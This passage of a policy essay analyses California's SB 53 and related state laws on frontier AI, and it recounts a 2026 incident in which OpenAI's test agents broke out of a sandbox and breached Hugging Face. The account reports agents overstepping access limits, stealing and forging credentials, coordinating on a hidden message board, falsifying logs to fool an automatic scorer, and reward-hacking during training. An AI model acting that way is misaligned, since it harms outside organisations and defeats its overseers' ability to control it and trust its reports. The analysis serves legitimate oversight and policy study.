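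Their recommendations did not always apply this reasoning. The section on incident reporting mostly covers what happens after release. The section on thresholds names preventing misuse and preventing harm from widespread deployment as two usual aims of safety policy. Neither aim covers a misaligned model that its developer has never released.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also warns, in its findings, of "catastrophic risks from both malicious uses and malfunctions". Its examples are hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, the same three that the experts had grouped together. Like Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, the findings create no duties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained malfunction more fully, as a mismatch between what a model does and what people wanted from it. Its example was a system trained to score points in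 a boat-racing video game. The system learned to drive in circles, hitting other boats and catching fire, because this earned more points than winning the race.

### Who must do what

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning by the same company counts towards the total. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to these definitions every year from 2027, but only the Legislature can make them.

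Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company tests for and mitigates dangerous capabilities, whether it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Legislators probably added those words because they thought a model could do things nobody had told it to do.

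A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. For smaller frontier developers, the report is short and gives the release date, intended uses and similar details. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. Giving a model to another company mainly for development or testing does not count as a release, so a model can be in use for months before any report appears.

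SB 53's main safeguard for models that a company has not yet released is a confidential report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public. The law does not specify how thorough the assessments must be, and the word "any" leaves it unclear whether a company that did none in a given quarter would have to submit anything.

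All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can also file reports. The form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use, so the Legislature evidently expected some incidents to happen before release.

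SB 53 bars companies from retaliating against employees who manage catastrophic risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or responsible colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection matters most when harm occurs inside the company, because an engineer may be the only witness. It does not cover contractors, and staff in other jobs must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

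The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework, fails to publish or report, or makes misleading statements about its compliance. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must report incidents.

### Publishing instead of a standard of care

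SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. SB 53 has no such requirement, although its findings state that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". The Assembly Committee described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that prescribes no particular standards and asks developers only to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

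Most of the arguments for this choice are in the expert report. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and companies in other industries have abused that kind of advantage. Tobacco manufacturers confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while paying for campaigns that cast doubt on them. Bommasani and colleagues thought that the state should not have to depend on AI companies' goodwill, though they did not accuse the companies of similar motives. Disclosure also adds fairly little work, since companies already produce much of the information for themselves, and American courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose plain facts than one that compels companies to state contested opinions. Anthropic's objection to SB 1047, that officials could not yet know which precautions work, also supports this choice.

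These reasons apply especially to misalignment. A fraud or a cyberattack has a victim who can complain, but a model that deceives its engineers during a test may leave no evidence outside the company. Without a duty to disclose, regulators might never learn about it.

Bommasani and colleagues also warned that transparency alone is not enough. They called their approach "trust but verify" and wanted outsiders to check companies' claims. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. The Legislature dropped that requirement to satisfy opponents and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The law requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors but sets no minimum for how much those assessors do.

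*The path for federal frontier AI governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that no frontier AI law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that all three leading developers have recently weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises. The objection is serious. A company that considers misalignment far-fetched could comply with SB 53 by writing that it will check for it once a year and then doing so. Journalists and rivals could point out how weak the published plan was, which may shame some companies into improving it, but the Attorney General could do nothing about it.

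SB 53 adds to existing legal duties and remedies without replacing them, so a person injured by a model can still sue its developer for negligence.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of these duties refer to "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The financial threshold is twice SB 1047's. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

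The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- *(A) Giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.* Help implies somebody who receives it, so this clause concerns misuse, and misuse would have justified it.
- *(B) Acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".* The model's conduct must be either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
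- *(C) "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user".* No crime is necessary, and neither is a human wrongdoer.

Clause B reworks SB 1047's autonomous-conduct clause, which applied to conduct with only "limited" oversight and covered a much wider range of crimes. Except for cyberattacks, Clause B still compares the model with a human, so the difficulty about state of mind remains. For a cyberattack, a court need only decide whether the model carried one out.

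On cyberattacks, SB 53 mainly covers what models do by themselves, whereas SB 1047 also covered a model that gave "precise instructions" for an attack on critical infrastructure. If a gang follows a model's instructions by hand and shuts down a power grid, the incident does not seem to fit any of SB 53's three clauses, because the advice was not about a listed kind of weapon, the model did not act unsupervised, and it did not evade anyone's control. This is odd because huge cyberattacks on the grid were one of the two examples Wiener had used to defend SB 1047. SB 53 does still cover some misuse, since a criminal who gives an agent its target and leaves it running would come under Clause B.

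Clause C comes closest to describing harm without a bad actor. If models did only what people told them, the clause would cover few cases, mainly those in which a saboteur or thief instructed a model to escape from its developer. The clause applies when a model evades the control of either its developer or its user, so it would cover a model that ignored the hospital using it, even if the developer could still switch the model off.

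The word "foreseeable" could weaken these provisions, because developers often cannot predict how a new model will behave. A company might argue that nobody could have foreseen the particular way its model went wrong. That argument should get harder to make as evidence of misbehaviour accumulates, since a company can foresee that a model may evade control without foreseeing exactly how.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

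The law lists four kinds of event that developers must report. They require very different amounts of harm.

| Incident | Harm required | Possible without a bad actor? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone or something gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out | Death or bodily injury | Yes, if the model copies its own weights, though theft is the obvious case |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm resulting from a risk on the scale of 50 people or $1 billion | Yes, under Clauses B and C |
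| Developers or users lose control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Yes |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Yes |

Among the reportable incidents that a misaligned model is likely to cause, loss of control requires the least physical harm. If an agent that runs a warehouse's forklifts ignores a command to stop and breaks a worker's leg, its developer probably has to report the incident. If an agent wipes a company's records and restoring them costs $20 million, the developer doesn't have to report it, because nobody was hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion. The law doesn't define "loss of control", so companies will have to decide whether a model that disobeyed briefly and then stopped was ever out of control.

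The deception category is the most unusual of the four because it is the only one that can apply before anyone suffers harm, and because it concerns something a mere tool could hardly do. For example, if a model deletes log entries so that engineers won't notice it has used a forbidden part of the network, the developer must report it if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law exempts evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". Developers run such tests routinely, and requiring them to report every deception they elicited would overwhelm the state with reports and might discourage testing. But a test of hacking skill is not designed to elicit deception, so a developer could still have to report a model that tampered with the logs during one.

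If a model broke into another company's server during a developer's tests but injured nobody, the developer would probably have nothing to report under SB 53 unless the model also hid what it was doing. SB 1047 might have required a report, because it listed behaviour that no user had requested as an incident in its own right if it increased the risk of critical harm. The EU's Code of Practice would require a report if the breach was serious.

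The Legislature narrowed the list through late amendments, which limited some categories to events that "actually result in harm", according to the Assembly Committee. This partly follows the experts' advice to begin with a tightly defined set of harms, since reporting systems in other fields have sometimes collected so much that officials missed what mattered. But Bommasani and colleagues also valued reports of near misses, which systems in other fields collect. A near miss may be the most useful warning anyone gets about a misaligned model. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to require monitoring of models during development as well, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

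### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, and stayed closer to SB 1047 on this point. A developer would have had to report a model that autonomously did something no user had requested, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. This would have applied even if nobody was injured and the model deceived no one. The break-in during testing could have qualified, although the company could have disputed whether it showed an increased risk of critical harm.

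Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to replace much of it with language based on California's. The revised act adopts SB 53's four kinds of incident and no longer lists unrequested behaviour as a separate kind. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, but it applies only to incidents that developers have to report.

Illinois took the same general approach in SB 315. According to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, three states have now enacted laws on frontier safety frameworks. When Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025, legislators in New York and Illinois were considering annual third-party audits. An auditor with access to a company's logs could look for unrequested AI behaviour that the company had missed or preferred not to classify as an incident.

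### Regulating the company

SB 53 places duties on developers, but it still decides which developers to cover by the computing power used to train their models. In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for basing coverage on the company rather than its models. As an illustration, they suggested covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. A covered company would have to manage the risks of all its relevant activities, whichever models they involved.

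Their case against regulating uses applies directly to harm without a bad actor. A deceptive or misaligned model probably became so during training. Its users will rarely be able to detect the problem, let alone fix it, and they may be its victims. A rule about how customers use a model makes little sense if the danger is that the model will blackmail or defraud them.

Regulating individual models has different problems. Thresholds based on computing power soon go out of date. Basing the law on dangerous properties instead, such as a tendency to deceive, would give companies a reason not to look for them. It is also hard to say when a model has become a new one if its developer keeps adjusting it. Some risks also involve more than one model. If a company uses a misaligned model to monitor its security or help build the next generation, the fault can spread to other models.

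The experts Newsom had appointed disagreed about thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against generic tests of company size, because small firms can build influential models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. Such tests might also cover a huge company in another industry merely for experimenting with AI. A test based on AI spending avoids covering that company but can still miss the small firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan accepted that their approach would miss dangerous models behind the frontier, and admitted that they had no very good answer for how to regulate those models.

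SB 53 falls between the two positions. It applies to a company that trains even one large model, but the heavier duties depend on the company's revenue. Much of the required framework concerns the company as a whole, including its security, internal governance and incident response. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described such a combination as a sensible intermediate step. The law also counts affiliates' revenue, which makes it harder for a developer to avoid the heavier duties by splitting into smaller companies.

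The law departs from their proposal in two ways that matter for misalignment. First, the framework has to cover only frontier models, so a developer can leave out a model below the computing threshold, however capable it is. Second, the law sets its other threshold by revenue rather than spending. Suppose that investors give a new company $5 billion to build a very powerful model, and the company uses it only for its own research. Because the company has almost no revenue, it does not have to write a safety framework or send the state summaries of risk from internal use. It must still report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause does not apply to it. A threshold based on spending would have covered this company. It has no customers who could misuse the model, but the model could still break out of a test.

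### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The law took effect in January 2026, and within six weeks a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking it. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released on February 5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says this was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety commitments. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests.

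A "High" rating calls for safeguards against both misuse and harmful behavior by the model itself. The system card describes measures against misuse, "designed to impede and disrupt threat actors". The Midas Project's complaint was about safeguards against the model's own behavior. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework also required protection against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put this protection in place before release.

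OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

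The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped international rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that a company with an unclear framework should clarify it before releasing a model. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, did not think the text was ambiguous. OpenAI's interpretation is somewhat reasonable, since a model that cannot work alone for long has less opportunity to do damage. But OpenAI could not confidently measure either the model's hacking ability or its autonomy, and it was much more cautious about the hacking ability.

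The dispute also exposes a weakness in requiring companies to follow plans they write themselves. OpenAI faced this complaint because it had promised safeguards against misalignment, and a competitor that had promised less would have had less to violate. SB 53 lets a company revise its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, so the easiest response to a complaint like this may be to make the next version vaguer. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

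The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The same safeguard came up again in July, after OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, Nolan (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment. OpenAI does choose most of what goes into the framework, but SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it has published. Johnston pointed out that the models in the breach had reportedly operated on their own for days, which made it much harder to argue that they lacked long-range autonomy.

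## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had got into part of its internal systems the weekend before. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to a swarm of AI agents and reported more than 17,000 recorded events. The company had told law enforcement but did not know who was behind the agents. It suspected that someone was misusing either a commercial model whose safeguards had been bypassed or an open-weight model without any. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own and that it had been testing them at the time.

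### How a test became a break-in

The test, ExploitGym, measures skill at hacking. Each agent receives a piece of software with a security flaw and has to exploit the flaw to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it already sold, and on a more capable research model that it never intended to release. OpenAI (2026) explained on July 21 that it had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking, to measure the most that the models could do. The agents worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment. They had no direct access to the internet, but they could install software through an internal service that was connected to it.

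The trouble had started two months earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published with it on August 26.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12–26 | During training runs, agents begin leaving each other messages on the software service, and some reach the internet. An internal team notices some of this in late May. |
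| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and decide that the run need not stop. |
| July 5–7 | After the service crashes, staff discover that agents had taken control of it. They repair it and resume testing. |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again. |
| July 10 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shares them. |
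| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 19–20 | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and connect its agents to the breach. |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials, and copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of other data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts, but it still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire outside investigators. The agents also used four exposed accounts on other services. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the attack when OpenAI identified its own models as the source, a week after the intrusion ended.

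OpenAI said at first that the models had wanted the test's answers. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later studied the agents' records at OpenAI's offices and found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automatic scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve properly. They had soon worked out how to produce the flags anyway, but they believed that the scorer would disqualify a flag obtained by the wrong route. The scorer did not check the route, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

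Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that their AI systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' working systems. OpenAI had announced a separate escape on July 20, when an unreleased model got out of its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. In April an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from an isolated system after a researcher asked it to try and to send a message if it succeeded. It then reached the wider internet, which was not part of the challenge, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. No law required developers to disclose such incidents, so other developers' silence in July was weak evidence that they had none.

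### No customer, no release, no intent to harm

The breach tests the argument for developer duties more directly than any earlier case. The research model, which did most of the damage, had no customers or deployer, and only a small number of OpenAI's staff had ever used it. The engineers wanted to take a measurement, and nothing in the published record suggests that any of them wanted to harm Hugging Face. A law against malicious users would have had nobody to punish, and a law that applied only at release would never have covered the research model.

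The breach is an imperfect example of harm without a bad actor, because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something, though only a target inside the sandbox. KQED wrote, "They were not told to leave the building." A sceptic could say that the breach shows what happens when a company builds a system for hacking and removes its safeguards, and that it reveals little about models doing ordinary work.

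OpenAI's investigation partly answers this. The agent that first tried to force its way to the internet, on May 8, was filling in a spreadsheet. The task referred to online files that the agent could not open, so it looked for another way to get them. Another agent, asked to recreate a software package, exploited an unknown flaw in its testing interface to copy the original. Both cases resemble the invoice agent that fetches a missing record from a supplier's network. They are evidence that models use methods nobody asked for, but they did far less damage than the breach, so they do not show that such behaviour often ends in serious crime.

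Some of the agents reasoned in writing that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then carried on, so they did not simply misunderstand their instructions. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

Safeguards against misuse had a mixed record in this episode. According to OpenAI's technical report, the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, so protection designed for customers might have worked here too, had it been on. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with other companies' commercial models, their filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from somebody planning one. Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead.

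### The human error objection

Some critics thought the talk of a rogue AI deflected too much blame from OpenAI. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI contractor, pointed out that the sandbox was never truly sealed because it was connected to the software service. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) reported that Khlaaf compared the setup with nuclear power plants, which often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. An unnamed OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitored agents doing internal work on its Codex platform but did not by default monitor models being evaluated.

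OpenAI's later disclosures strengthened this objection. Its staff saw warning signs in May, let the run continue after the June alert, and restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken control of the software service. The leaders handling that July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

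The test was also badly suited to agents that rarely gave up. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198.

All this is consistent with there being no bad actor, which means only that nobody intended harm. Whether anybody was at fault depends on how careful they were, and a company that intends no harm can still leave open a connection it should have closed. OpenAI's account therefore supports the claim that there was no bad actor, but a company claims too much if it treats that as proof that nobody was at fault.

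Human error alone does not explain the event. An ordinary program with the same connection would have installed its software and stopped, but this model had learned to look for ways around obstacles. In a training run that contributed to the model, OpenAI found rising rates of elaborate cheating, such as searching for hidden files and probing the network, and the training had rewarded that cheating. OpenAI had also deliberately trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents. One can call this human error too, but the error is then training a misaligned model, so human error and misalignment are parts of the same explanation.

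Different explanations of the breach suggest different laws. If it was mainly a failure of care, the remedy is fairly conventional. The law could require developers to disconnect dangerous tests from outside networks, monitor them, and give somebody the authority and the duty to stop them. Inspectors could check these precautions without any theory of why models misbehave. Opponents of new legislation could add that negligence law already requires companies to take reasonable care, but it applies after the damage is done, and the victim has to know whom to sue, which Hugging Face did not know on July 16.

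If careful containment would also have failed, the conventional remedy is not enough. The OpenAI employee who spoke to Booth said the company always tries to patch such escapes, but "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, thought people should prepare for a world in which even best practices fall short. On that view, the law must also address the model's tendencies, for example by requiring developers to test its behaviour before staff use it widely, or to pause training if it keeps trying to escape.

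The evidence favours the first reading for this breach, since OpenAI had several chances to stop it with ordinary measures. It is less clear that those measures will contain the next model. The duty belongs to the developer on either reading, because no one else chose how the model was trained, connected or monitored.

Outsiders have had little opportunity to judge how careful OpenAI was. Wijk and colleagues worked at the company for a total of six days and took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Their investigation covered June 26 to July 13, which left out the warnings in May. According to Mission Local, they agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company responded. The public depends mostly on OpenAI's account and on what state officials can get from the company to answer those questions.

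### Why SB 53 did not require a report

OpenAI voluntarily told the public about its role. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the breach with the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53, which New York and Illinois define identically. They found that three clearly did not apply and that it was doubtful that the fourth did.

The categories of unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control both apply only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Nobody was hurt, so neither applies, although many people would call this event a loss of control.

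The agents' conduct closely fits the statute's description of a catastrophic risk. They carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and they arguably evaded their developer's control. But nothing Hugging Face reported comes close to the law's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage.

The fourth, deception, requires no injury. The model must have used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and the incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

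When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden anything. Wijk and colleagues later found falsified entries, all on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the agents' records they evaluated. In every case where an agent explained itself, it was trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI could argue that the agents deceived the scorer rather than their developer. California could reply that the scorer belonged to OpenAI, and that a person who later relied on the same records would also have been misled. The agents also forged administrator credentials on OpenAI's own systems, which looks more like deception aimed at a control.

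News reports disagreed with Arnold and Llerena about the second condition. KQED wrote that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation. But in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, the exception appears in only one of the law's four categories, deception, and covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not whether agents would falsify their records or attack a real company, so on the wording of the law the exception did not apply.

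Arnold and Llerena thought the third condition was the hardest to meet, because a breach with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. That seems right judging by the damage alone, but the statute's test is what an incident demonstrates. OpenAI called this one a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. After saying so publicly, OpenAI would have some difficulty arguing to a regulator that the breach revealed no materially greater risk.

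California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, interpreted SB 53's reporting requirement more narrowly. Its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He spoke sixteen days before the public learned about the falsified records. A spokesperson for the office said SB 53 was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

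Snow's finding is defensible, and it is a serious criticism of the law. Officials can rarely tell whether a model deceived its developer, or how much the risk has grown, before an investigation. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a report only once these facts are known, when the report is what would provide them. They propose that companies report events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in fields such as hacking, or that expose a security failure. The breach meets all three criteria.

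Supporters of the earlier, broader bills felt vindicated. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, said that the version the legislature originally passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the breach, and that the law "shouldn't give them a choice". Senator Wiener believed that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He may be right about the duties to take precautions and undergo audits, but he is probably too confident about reporting, because SB 1047 also required that an incident demonstrably increase the risk of a catastrophe.

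### The official investigations

State attorneys general could question OpenAI without a reporting law. On August 3, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird announced a letter from a coalition of 15 states (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). City & State PA (2026) reported that attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve a wide range of records, including material about the unreleased model and how the company discovered the incident. The states also demanded that OpenAI stop the testing that had led to the hack, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*. But a developer that permanently stops testing its models for hacking skill will know less about them when it releases them.

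Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, warned of what can happen when companies release powerful AI systems without sufficient safeguards. His warning is reasonable, but OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage. Even officials responding to this breach tended to assume that AI systems become dangerous only once they are released.

Alabama issued a subpoena on August 24 to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also opened an investigation. *California Subpoenas OpenAI Over AI Cybersecurity Risks* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported a subpoena in early October. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16.

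California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also alleges that the company refused to give details of all these incidents and answered subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI objected that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*).

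No court has tested these allegations yet, and nobody has published a definition of "loss of control" that would show what the 80 incidents have in common. Most of them may have been trivial. But if the figure is even roughly right, the state learned of dozens of relevant events only because one became a scandal, and it then had to go to court over the details. OpenAI's reply also supports the case for a general reporting duty, because if every major developer has the same problem, a state that learns about it by suing one of them will see only a small part of it.

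### OpenAI's request and the objection from rivals

On August 21 OpenAI, which had opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53, asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web, it wanted the law to make developers monitor these models for potentially serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

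The proposed definition describes the Hugging Face breach precisely, but it would miss some of the agents' earlier conduct. From May to early July, they mostly broke into OpenAI's own systems. The definition would also exclude an agent that deceives its engineers without touching another company's data. A law built around this definition might have required monitoring that caught the agents in May, but their conduct would not clearly have counted as an incident until it had a victim other than OpenAI.

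Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which makes AI control systems, thought the new duties could protect OpenAI from competition. Monitoring requires staff, technology and computing power, which a large company can afford more easily than a new one. As Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out, OpenAI had used the same argument against state rules a year earlier, when it told Newsom that large firms could bear the costs of compliance but "early-stage teams often cannot". OpenAI described the new safeguards as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research", which suggests that the burden is real.

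How much this objection matters depends on whom the amendment would cover. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so a start-up would be exempt if legislators kept that limit. If they extended monitoring to every frontier developer, Kimura's worry would be justified, but so would the extension, since a small company's model can break into a server just as a large company's can. Kimura accepted that the rules might both help OpenAI and be necessary.

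Competition is another reason for a common rule. The Next Web reported that a Google DeepMind employee doubted voluntary restraint would spread, because only the leading companies are in a position to slow down. Nathan Calvin mocked parts of OpenAI's announcement but welcomed this request. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers, and that it helps for them to hear it from OpenAI.

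No such amendment appears to have passed. OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislative session ended on August 31. Newsom did sign two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that set up a state-recognised system of AI audits with independent verification organisations, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). These organisations resemble the private certifiers that Dean Ball proposed. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the things California needed to do.

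### Moving duties from release to internal use

Arnold and Llerena argue that models can increasingly endanger outsiders before customers have access to them, contrary to the assumption behind laws that apply only from release. Developers will probably be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models. Their internal models will usually be more capable than the ones they sell, and engineers may run them with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI did here. If companies use these models to speed up their own research, the gap between the models they have and the ones outsiders know about may grow.

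If the law only requires a company to finish testing a model before releasing it, a research model that nobody plans to sell has no testing deadline. The company's most capable model may then face the fewest legal checks.

The phrase "internal use" can mislead, however, if it suggests a finished model that staff use for their daily work. OpenAI monitored that kind of use carefully, but the agents first broke out during training and then during evaluation. In a later policy statement, OpenAI said that for its next model, Astra, it had begun monitoring everything the agents do, including their written reasoning, and had added an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before broader internal deployment. The evaluation is sensible, but it would have come too late to stop what happened in May, while the monitoring might have come early enough. A legal duty would therefore have to begin when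 a model in training first gets tools that could affect other computers.

Regulators can set rules for how developers run dangerous models: which networks a model can reach, who monitors it, and who must stop the run when an alarm sounds. They can't simply forbid developers to run such models, which is why SB 1047 exempted reasonable evaluation from its ban on use. OpenAI's staff had the information they needed to stop on June 27. A rule requiring them to pause while someone senior investigated would have delayed testing by only a few days.

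Reporting duties need more careful drafting. If a company has to report only what its own risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum standard for them, the company has a reason to assess risks less thoroughly. Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements for these assessments and let companies combine less urgent events into periodic, anonymised reports. For a developer with 80 minor losses of control, this would be much more suitable than 80 separate filings within 15 days. They would also let agencies demand details, since SB 53 requires little more than a date and a short summary.

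The risk of misuse alone would not justify most of these duties. A legislator worried only about thieves and spies would still want developers to guard an unreleased model's weights, but would have no reason to make them monitor whether a model in training breaks into systems without being told to.

California could impose them without changing which companies SB 53 covers. The law already counts a company as a frontier developer once it begins training a large enough model, but its definition of "deploy" depends on giving the model to somebody else.

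## Who answers in court when nobody intended the harm

New duties on developers would be less necessary if courts could already punish OpenAI for the breach of Hugging Face or make it pay damages. The Trump administration takes roughly this view. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026).

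Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security called it "unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell models to do (quoted in Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

### Hacking law and intent

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its most basic offence is intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*). OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers without permission and copied private code. If OpenAI's staff had done this, prosecutors would have had an easy case. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the published reports would read like an indictment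 that included a confession if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

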